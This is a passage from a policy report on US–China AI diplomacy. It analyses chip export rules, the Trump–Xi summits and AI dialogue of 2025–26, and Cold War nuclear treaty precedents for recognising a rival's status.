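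Chinese companies also had access to advanced chips without clear permission. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce Biden's last major chip rule, and for almost a year it was unclear whether the controls covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source who told Reuters that companies with Chinese ties might have obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips abroad during that time. The government then closed the gap but let data centres keep running the chips they had. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence for that number. The gap is also poor evidence that the government intended to allow the access, since governments are often lax by accident.

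In November 2026 American policy moved towards denying China access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, chips that they may not import. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already provide that much computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

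The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of the chips' combined speed, which comes to about 750 H200s. Sixteen H100s, which calculate as fast as H200s, can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. On a rough estimate from that rate, a Chinese company that rented just under the threshold could complete a training run as large as the one behind Kimi K2 Thinking in about nine weeks, while a run the size of Grok 3's would take it more than fourteen years. The rule lets Chinese companies train efficient models on rented chips but makes it much harder for them to copy the American method of using enormous amounts of compute.

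Both rules are compatible with keeping a lead. Only the November rule looks like denial, and only a partial one. Neither is much evidence about primacy, though H200 sales keep Chinese companies on American hardware, which Rubio would presumably like.

There may also be no settled aim behind the rules. Commerce issued the November rule, but the Treasury and White House national security staff wrote it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting late against a company suspected of diverting chips, and that Trump later suggested Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump said he understood both sides. He left the same day for Asia, where he expected to see Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see a clear trend since 2022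 towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The January rule was one of the larger interruptions to that trend, and tariff revenue and a trade truce may explain it as well as any theory of dominance.

### The argument that recognition is impossible

Someone who takes the official language at its word could argue as follows:

1. American policy is dominance in AI.
2. Dominance excludes an acknowledged equal.
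3. No administration will formally abandon the policy.

The argument that Washington will not recognise China as a co-equal holder of frontier AI assumes that the United States seeks dominance and that dominance rules out an equal. Each premise sounds right, but the argument works only if "dominance" means the same thing in both. If it means a lead, speeches, strategies and chip rules strongly support the first premise, but the second is doubtful. If it means primacy, the second premise is true almost by definition, but the evidence for the first is largely a presidential quotation, a press release and some phrases about standards. If it means denying China frontier AI, China cannot be a holder, and a government that consistently sought this would not license sales of H200 chips to China.

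Even the documents that support the first premise have limited force. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio describe the Action Plan as a set of policy recommendations. It follows from an executive order, which a president can revoke in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

The second premise is weakest where a leader can grant a rival equal legal rights and stay ahead. The space race, the Action Plan's own comparison, is an example. In 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which gave both countries the same duties, and the United States still won the race.

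A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the Outer Space Treaty banned territorial claims and nuclear weapons in orbit but did not limit how fast anyone could get to the Moon. An AI agreement might limit AI development itself, and equal limits would constrain the leader most. Depending on how high it was set, a cap on total compute would either end the American lead at once or let China catch up. If the agreement capped the size of each training run and American companies reached the cap first, Chinese companies, which are about seven months behind, could be training equally large models within a year.

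Sullivan's version of the aim, to keep as large a lead as possible, is incompatible with accepting a limit that slows the leader. The aim of staying first is easier to reconcile with a limit, because the United States would keep its advantage in total compute under a cap on each training run. The cap would not guarantee that it stayed ahead, but it has no such guarantee now.

The reply also does not account for agreements that impose equal duties without limiting capability. Under Mallaby's proposal, each government would review models before release, but both could keep training bigger ones, so the agreement would not restrict the American lead. It would still conflict with the Action Plan, because Mallaby wants both governments to ban open weights, which the White House encourages, and the White House distrusts burdensome rules in general.

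As for the third premise, administrations do rewrite their strategies. Scott R. Anderson of Brookings notes that the 2025 strategy drops the explicit focus on major-power competition that Biden and the first Trump administration shared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the document is as likely to be forgotten as to become foundational, partly because the White House did not consult widely when drafting it, and a crisis over Taiwan could bring great-power competition back. But such changes help the case for recognition less than one might hope, because the passages that leave room for China are as easy to discard as the rest, and the desire for a technological lead has so far persisted through a change of party.

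A president may not need to formally abandon the policy of American dominance. The White House announced a race for global dominance in AI, and six months later the Department of War said it did not want to dominate China, but nobody withdrew the earlier document. A president could sign an agreement with equal duties, point to the number of American chips, and announce that American dominance was secure. Making that claim would be much harder if the agreement called the two countries equals.

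### Bargaining from a lead

The administration's strategies treat American strength as a source of bargaining power. The Department of War wants a military position that lets Trump negotiate favourable terms, and the White House writes that countries that respect American strength are more receptive to US peace efforts. Neither says that bargaining over an advantage would make it useless. People who work on AI policy disagree about when to negotiate.

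Advocates of an early deal believe that the American lead is shrinking. Mallaby holds that the chip controls have failed to keep powerful AI from China, and the lag of open-weight models has shortened since 2024. If this continues, Washington will get worse terms each year. Today it might get an agreement that leaves it with several times China's compute. If China could make its own advanced chips, it would have little reason to sign such an agreement, because it would gain little from relaxed American controls.

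Those who would wait believe the American lead is about to grow. McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as models need more compute, so concessions now would help a competitor just as the controls began to have more effect. Washington also could not take back chips it had sold if Beijing later broke its promises. And the controls may be worth more if kept than if traded away. Sullivan argued in 2022, with Russia in mind, that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

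The H200 rule should disappoint both camps. It sets conditions for exporters and their customers but requires no commitment on AI from the Chinese government. Those who see chip access as leverage will think Washington used some of it without getting a limit on AI in return, and those who want to protect the American lead will object to the sales themselves.

If Larson and Shevchenko are right about how much China values status, Beijing might accept an equal seat in place of some of the chips it wants. An administration that mainly wants a lead would grant China the seat more readily than the chips, but for one that wants primacy, the seat would be the hardest concession to make.

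If Washington and Beijing both expect the gap between them to close, Washington has reason to seek an agreement soon and Beijing has reason to wait. If both expect it to widen, their incentives are reversed. On these calculations alone, they would want an agreement at the same time only if each feared it was losing ground, which is possible because estimates of the gap vary so much with the test used. Otherwise, both would have to fear an uncontrolled race more than they valued a better position in it.

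## What Trump and Xi agreed in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two governments published separate accounts of each meeting, which differ on some of the points most relevant to this report. The White House left AI out of its list of results from the May 2026 meeting in Beijing. Six months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted an understanding about military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

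### Busan and the "G2"

Shortly before meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump announced on social media that "the G2" was about to convene. The term comes from American economists who proposed in the 2000s that the United States and China steer the world economy together. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Busan deal lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, drop export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers, and calls the result "a massive victory".

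Of the five acts of recognition, Trump's post looks most like a declaration of equality, because it puts the United States and China in a group of their own without ranking them. But a group of two can still have a leader, and Trump attached no duties to the post, did not mention AI, and had called for unchallenged American dominance in technology three months earlier. In practice, Washington was negotiating about trade, with China as its main counterpart.

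### A doctrine from Beijing

During Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used ever since. Xi gave strategic stability a much wider meaning than American specialists do. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump meeting charts course for constructive strategic stability* (2026), he defined it as a stability in which cooperation is the mainstay, competition is moderate, differences are manageable and peace is promised. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. presidents agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (2026) reports that he also said it would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond". He presumably wants Trump's successor to keep it.

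The White House put the same phrase near the top of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit and added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The rest mostly lists deals. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, as well as at least $17 billion of American farm goods each year, and two new boards would handle trade and investment.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compares the two accounts and concludes that Washington gained deals while Beijing gained a doctrine. She writes that the Americans wanted competition to be calm enough to bring economic and political benefits, while the Chinese "emphasized hierarchy, status, and rules of conduct". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said stability included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's core interests and its path of development.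 Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House did not mention it.

Liu also notes that the new institutions cover little. The Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips and AI. She still sees some value in the boards, since a standing forum outlasts any single purchase. But a body that avoids the most sensitive technologies is a poor place to settle who may hold frontier AI.

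Analysts disagree about how much Trump conceded by adopting the phrase. The Carnegie Endowment found his acceptance unexpected, and significant even if the two sides interpret the framework differently. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* describes a more practical purpose for Beijing, which is to prolong the trade truce, forestall new tariffs and export controls, and give China more time. There is little sign that Trump also accepted what Beijing means by the phrase.

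The announcement of the summit's AI result also came from Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI and that China and the United States should work together as "two major AI powers". The White House had not formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed it in interviews.

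### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States made the dialogue official in September, during Xi's state visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, under which the two countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. They will also open a channel for incidents. At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

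The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that by 17 November no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It would therefore be hard to accuse a government of breaking the agreement if it kept quiet about a dangerous model.

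Still, the arrangement is symmetrical. Either government may warn the other, which makes sense only if both have models that could cause serious trouble, and no third country takes part. The United States is in effect negotiating with China as its main counterpart, this time specifically about AI. It is unclear whether the arrangement could grow into shared decision-making. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His words might leave room for a council of two governments, since that would not be global. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

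The two governments have held at least one session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese commerce ministry statement that the first session took place during the trade talks that preceded the September summit. This explains why both governments wrote about the "next" exchange when they announced a new dialogue. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview the day after mentions a separate session, so they do not establish that a second round took place.

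Holding the first session inside trade talks means that it is run by negotiators who know each other and can speak for their leaders. By contrast, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. But trade negotiators can also exchange concessions on one issue for concessions on another, which gives Americans who want to keep safety talks separate from chip sales reason to worry. Brookings lists China's access to American models and the future of the chip controls among the questions the dialogue still has to face.

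### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC on his return that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

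Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a vaguer version, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal and does not mention military decisions, so the more specific understanding depends on Bessent's account. That account is plausible enough, because Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would extend that principle to other major uses of force.

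If Bessent described it accurately, this is the only result of the four meetings that gives the United States and China the same substantive duty concerning AI. That makes it an example of the fourth act of recognition, identical duties and decision rights, but a very weak one. The two governments have published no common text and no means of checking compliance. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target, or by approving a plan days before machines carry it out. The United States also gives up little, since Pentagon policy already requires human judgment over the use of force. The rule covers only how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't limit what either country may build or require other countries to give anything up.

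This may be why agreement was possible. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued before the Beijing summit that military AI was the easiest subject for the two governments to make progress on, because neither wants to escalate by accident. It expected talks to prevent crises at best, not to settle the rivalry. An understanding about human involvement suits that modest purpose, but it doesn't show that the United States accepts China as an equal, since a government can want to avoid an accidental war with a rival of any rank.

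The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, which could eventually include firmer commitments on AI. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks at a joint meeting, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Russia takes part in the nuclear talks, but the AI dialogue is only between the United States and China.

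The Miami meeting will take place around the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. According to AsiaOne, the meeting seems likely to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the tariff truce. Bessent did not mention a new AI agreement for Miami. An AI agreement among all the G20 members looks unlikely because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi, so any AI result would probably come from the two of them.

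### Two versions of each agreement

The accounts differ in small ways that would matter to anyone drafting a treaty.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship, May | "fairness and reciprocity" | Moderate competition and manageable differences |
| AI dialogue, May | Absent from the White House list | The leaders agreed to start one |
| Basis of the relationship, September | "Fair and Reciprocal", in the title of the White House list | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" |
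| Name of the dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange, September | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in major military actions | AI "always remains under human control" |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list of the September outcomes, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. A later article from Xinhua's Korean service attributed the new term to Trump and the old one to Xi. The disagreement is trivial by itself, but it shows that the two governments may not share a definition even when one has been announced as agreed. A treaty on frontier AI would depend on definitions much more than a dialogue does.

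The addition of "respect" is more significant. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the Washington visit had given the relationship "new substance", then lists respect alongside fairness and reciprocity. American officials have not emphasised the word. It is missing from the title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September visit. Bessent instead used the language of trade deficits, "balance and reciprocity", in the November speech summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

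Even "reciprocity" may not mean the same thing to both governments. In Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), a longer Korean account of the Shenzhen meeting, the corresponding word is *daedeung*, which ordinarily means equal footing. Its Chinese counterpart, *duideng*, is also the usual translation of "reciprocal" in Trump's reciprocal tariffs. An American can read the formula as a promise to match China's tariffs and market access, while a Chinese reader can take it as an acknowledgement that the two countries are equals. Larson and Shevchenko's work on status suggests that the second meaning would matter a good deal to Beijing, though Washington has neither affirmed it nor needed to deny it.

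The same Korean account contains the nearest thing to a declaration of equality. Trump reportedly said that the United States and China are both very strong and should lead together in promoting world peace and stability. Xinhua left this out of its shorter English report. The remark is about power in general, and the public version is a Chinese state agency's paraphrase. Trump often flatters his hosts, so it would be rash to treat the remark as policy, but his own "G2" post suggests a similar view, which is a reason to give it some weight.

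### Bessent's two superpowers

Bessent has come closest to describing China's rank in AI on behalf of the administration. In an interview in May 2026, he called the United States and China "the two AI superpowers" and said that talks were possible because "we are in the lead". He thus placed China in a class that includes no American ally, but ranked it second to the United States.

He has kept to this position. In his November speech he said the two countries could show how to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", which suggests that both have them. Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry.

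The reason he gave for talking is harder to interpret than his ranking. He may have meant that Beijing negotiates because it is behind and fears the result, or that Washington can safely negotiate because it is ahead. Or he may only have wanted to reassure Americans who see any talks with China as weakness. If Washington talks only because its lead makes talking safe, it would lose its reason to talk as China approached parity, just when China's claim to equal treatment was strongest. If Beijing talks because it is behind, parity would weaken China's motive instead. On either of these readings, the talks depend on the American lead, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that lets China catch up.

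Xi used almost the same label in September, but as a reason for the United States to treat China differently. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state outlet, he told Trump that both countries are AI powers and should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. With the chip controls in force, this was probably a request to relax them. Bessent did not draw that conclusion from the label, and he said in November that the administration would keep "proper chip restrictions" in place. Bessent has therefore acknowledged China's strength without recognising China as a co-equal.

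### How much Washington has conceded

Someone who thinks Washington already treats China as an equal can point to the meetings. Summits in themselves confer status, and Bessent boasted that the two countries' leaders had never met face to face so often in a single year. Trump accepted a framework that Xi proposed, and the AI channel gives both governments the same access to each other. No American ally has a comparable arrangement in which its leader and Trump discuss the future of AI as heads of the two leading AI powers.

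The opposite case is that the agreements require little of the United States. Washington has agreed to talk, to open a channel for events that nobody has publicly defined, and to observe a principle about military decisions that its own armed forces already accept. China has no vote on American AI policy, no right to inspect an American data centre and no promise of chips. CBS News reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In November Washington tightened the chip rules just before a summit, which suggests it did not think it needed China's consent.

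On AI, the second case is stronger. The clear results amount to the second of the five acts, negotiation with China as the main counterpart. The Shenzhen understanding goes a little further, but only if Beijing agrees with Bessent's description of it. The first case has more force for the relationship as a whole. But a president who calls China a partner in leading the world can still refuse it a veto over training runs, because general standing does not automatically extend to a particular technology.

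Critics who favour a harder line worry less about AI clauses than about what the United States might give up elsewhere for a warmer relationship. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, noted before the Washington summit that a White House review was holding up arms sales to Taiwan worth more than $14 billion. Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Heritage did not expect a major change of policy in September, but it thought Xi would press for further delay and try to draw Washington closer to his position. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Earlier presidents had said the same, so the statement alone is little evidence of a change in policy.

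An expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations expected that Beijing could describe American measures to counter Chinese overcapacity or deter a conflict as violations of the new framework. A vague doctrine can constrain a government without imposing any legal duty, because each new restriction does diplomatic damage. In an early test, Washington issued the November chip rule anyway, and neither of Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen mentions a complaint about it, though Xi may have made one privately. So far, the framework does not seem to have stopped the United States from restricting Chinese AI.

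The assumption that Beijing is eager for a G2 may also be wrong. Liu calls the Beijing summit "G-2 choreography but not G-2 architecture". In her view, Xi enjoys being treated as Washington's principal counterpart but does not want to share the work of running the world. Her example is the war in Iran. Washington wanted Beijing to help solve the crisis, but Beijing had little interest in replacing the United States as a provider of security, and its statement was limited to dialogue and a ceasefire. Chinese leaders have long been wary of the label. Premier Wen Jiabao publicly rejected the idea of a G2 in 2009, and in 2025 Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would include developing countries.

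This reluctance complicates any agreement with two holders, because they would have to keep everyone else below the frontier. Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from giving away their best models and tell developing countries that they may not build their own. China would gain the rank that Larson and Shevchenko expect it to want, but lose some of its claim to speak for countries outside the agreement. Liu writes that Beijing prefers "status without overextension". If she is right, Xi might welcome an American offer of equal rights but could refuse it because of the equal duties attached.

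## Earlier cases in which Washington accepted or refused a rival's status

The United States has been deciding what status to give its nuclear rivals since the 1960s, and some of those decisions were much more generous than its current language about dominance. In 1969 the Senate consented to a treaty that classed Communist China, whose government Washington did not recognise, as a nuclear power. In 1972 Congress endorsed a text on Soviet–American equality with only four votes against in the House. Yet no administration has been willing to say that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, though few experts doubt it.

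### China and the 1967 cut-off

China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Washington still recognized the government in Taiwan as the government of China. Officials under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had discussed attacking the mainland's nuclear sites before deciding against it. Other officials were studying how a Chinese bomb would affect the nonproliferation agreement they hoped to reach with Moscow.

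Until 1964, the United States had insisted that China take part in the nuclear agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Position Paper*, a document from that year in the State Department's historical series, advised negotiators to stop mentioning this condition, because Beijing was expected to refuse and its refusal would have prevented an agreement. If the Soviets asked, the Americans should reply that China ought to join but that the question could wait. Israel, India, Sweden, Japan and West Germany could already build a bomb if they chose to, and the paper described five nuclear powers as "far preferable to a world of ten or twenty". It also expressed the hope that an agreement would isolate China further.

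The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty first had to classify China when they needed to define a nuclear-weapon state. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, traces the definition in his history of it (English edition, International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2017) to a draft that the American and Soviet co-chairs of the Geneva disarmament committee presented in August 1967. Under Article IX, a state qualifies if it "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). This kept other countries from gaining the status by testing later. China qualified because it had carried out five tests by then, the last of them four days before the cut-off.

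American and Soviet diplomats had already negotiated a treaty clause about China that did not name it. In the 1963 test ban talks, the Americans wanted a right to withdraw if a country outside the treaty set off a nuclear explosion. Averell Harriman, their chief negotiator, warned that the Senate would probably not ratify the treaty without it. Timerbaev writes that the Soviets resisted any wording that hinted at China. The two sides agreed to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, and the NPT uses the same formula.

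The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allowed governments that did not recognise each other to be members. A state can join by depositing its papers in London, Moscow or Washington, so Beijing could have joined without dealing with the Americans. Taiwan signed in 1968 as the Republic of China, and Beijing did not join until 1992.

China's status seems to have caused little trouble when the Senate debated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1969. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opened by arguing that nuclear weapons must not reach Israel or the Arab states, according to JTA's *Fulbright Argues for Nuclear Treaty, Warns of Threat from Israel, Arab Weapons* (1969). Other senators worried about American obligations to allies. Sam Ervin of North Carolina proposed a statement that the treaty did not oblige Americans to defend non-nuclear states,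 but it failed by 25 to 69, according to Voteview (1969), a database of congressional votes. Voteview also lists the defeats of Strom Thurmond's proposal on nuclear arrangements within NATO, by 17 to 77, and John Tower's proposal to keep the right to arm regional defence organisations, by 17 to 75. Thomas Dodd's proposal that Washington and Moscow deposit their ratifications at the same time got 15 votes.

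None of these proposals dealt with China or the cut-off date. Time's *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, a news report on the vote, mentioned China as a gap in the treaty. Even the treaty's warmest supporters admitted it was imperfect, and neither France nor China had joined. Senators may have complained about the date rule in speeches, but if many had objected to it, one of them would probably have forced a vote. They were not simply inattentive. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a law journal article from the period, quotes a description of the treaty as the most important agreement to come before the Senate since the NATO pact.

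During his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon called for a delay in ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. As president, he wanted the Senate to approve it to ease the way for arms talks with Moscow. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger (1969), relayed Nixon's order in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* that officials publicly deny that the treaty created any new American commitments abroad. The Senate consented by 83 votes to 15.

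The vote suggests that senators can accept a hostile government as a holder if the text presents its position as a historical fact. But they gave up very little at the time. China was denouncing the treaty, and the United States would have had the same duties if China had never existed. Article VIII requires every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to approve any amendment, so China gained a veto only in 1992, when it joined, 23 years after the Senate had consented to that rule. An AI agreement like the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted would give China its vetoes on the first day, and senators could hardly overlook them.

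### Equal in principle, unequal in missiles

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and Nixon opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In Moscow on 26 May 1972, he and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as a "holding action" that would buy time for a fuller agreement.

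The freeze left the Soviet Union with more of almost everything it covered. The main text gave no totals for land-based missiles, so the land-based figures below are the usual American counts from the time. The submarine figures come from the protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972).

| Frozen or capped item | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
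| Submarine launchers, before any replacement of older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union had to scrap an older launcher for each submarine launcher it added above 740, and the United States had to do the same above 656. The totals were therefore 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet advantage of more than a third.

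Nixon could defend this because the agreement left out much of what the United States was ahead in. The United States had about three times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union and was putting several warheads on each missile, which Article IV permitted as modernisation. The freeze also mostly constrained the Soviet Union, which was building launchers quickly while the United States was not.

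The negotiators disagreed about whose weapons to count. The Soviets wanted to count British and French submarines on the American side, and reserved the right to build more of their own if NATO allies added to theirs. The Americans rejected this. The two sides also could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the Americans announced their own definition and hoped Moscow would respect it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* attributes part of the difficulty to geography, since the United States had to protect allies overseas while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours.

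Three days after the missile agreements, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations. The two governments based peaceful relations on recognising each other's security interests according to "the principle of equality", and disavowed "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage". This is the closest Washington has come to declaring itself the equal of a rival, although the wording concerns security interests and not overall rank. Moscow attached great importance to the document. Georgy Arbatov, the Soviet Union's best-known specialist on America, treated it in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations* as a statement of the legal principles that governed the relationship, above all peaceful coexistence. Kissinger later wrote that the principles were not a legal contract.

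The U.S. Congress (1972) quoted and endorsed the passage on equality in its resolution authorising Nixon to accept the Interim Agreement. Members were more troubled by the agreement's numerical ceilings. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State who distrusted the Soviets, wanted equality to apply to the ceilings as well. He proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level.

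The House had approved the agreement by 330 to 7 in August. On 14 September the Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972), and on 25 September the House accepted the amended resolution by 308 to 4. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty, which put the same limits on both sides, by 88 to 2. Some critics thought the agreements did too little to restrain the United States. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie argued that the limits on missile defence had largely removed the case for new offensive weapons, including missiles with several warheads.

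Jackson got his equal ceilings in November 1974, when President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each country to 2,400 missiles and bombers. But Americans were turning against détente, the policy of relaxing tensions with Moscow. Congress soon tied Soviet trade to freer emigration through another amendment named after Jackson. A year after Vladivostok, Soviet and Cuban support for one side in Angola's civil war made the promise not to seek unilateral advantage look worthless. Ford stopped using the word "détente" in 1976, when Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination.

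Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. It set equal ceilings of 2,400 strategic missile launchers and bombers for each side, to fall later to 2,250, which met the main demand of the Jackson amendment. Jackson still called the treaty appeasement, partly because it let the Soviets keep a class of heavy missile the United States lacked. The Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only 9 votes to 6. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Senate never voted on it, though both governments roughly observed its limits until 1986.

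SALT II might have failed even if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan, since the committee vote was close and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. But equal limits on weapons could not protect it from anger over Soviet actions elsewhere. An AI treaty with China would be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan, even if its limits on computing power were fair.

### Vulnerability that Washington will not declare

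In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their citizens unprotected from each other's missiles. Each country could have two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could do terrible damage to the other even after suffering a first strike. The treaty made this close to a legal principle until George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002.

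Washington has never accepted mutual vulnerability with China as a principle. Chinese missiles have been able to reach the continental United States since the early 1980s. The Pentagon counted more than 600 Chinese warheads in 2024 and expected over 1,000 by 2030. In 2010 the Obama administration made strategic stability with China a goal of its nuclear policy, and in 2012 a State Department advisory board recommended treating mutual vulnerability as a fact of life. Neither Obama, Trump in his first term, nor Biden adopted that recommendation as public policy.

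Some people want an American president to acknowledge that the United States could not count on disarming China. They argue that if Chinese leaders suspect the United States hopes to destroy most of their missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the rest, they have good reason to build more missiles and put them on higher alert. An acknowledgement might weaken that motive and make Chinese officials more willing to discuss limits. Its advocates add that the United States would be conceding only an ability it does not have.

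Opponents think the statement could make China feel safe from nuclear attack and so take more risks with conventional forces, for instance around Taiwan. Japan and other allies might doubt that the United States would still risk its own cities to defend them. The statement could also weaken the case at home for missile defence and for weapons that can hit Chinese launchers, which might limit the damage in a war even if they could not prevent it. Beijing might welcome the statement and keep expanding its arsenal. If a later president withdrew it, the United States would seem to be announcing that it intended to make only China vulnerable.

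Both camps can cite China's recent build-up as evidence, because it shows that Beijing wants a much larger force but took place while Washington was withholding the acknowledgement. The opponents' point about allies is harder to answer, because reassuring Beijing can conflict with reassuring Tokyo. But the United States has not gained any agreement that limits Chinese nuclear weapons by staying silent.

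Trump has since made it less likely that the United States will acknowledge its vulnerability to China. Earlier administrations designed national missile defences against small arsenals such as North Korea's and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a much larger shield that would also protect the country from "peer" adversaries. An official who now said the United States must live with vulnerability to China would contradict the programme's purpose.

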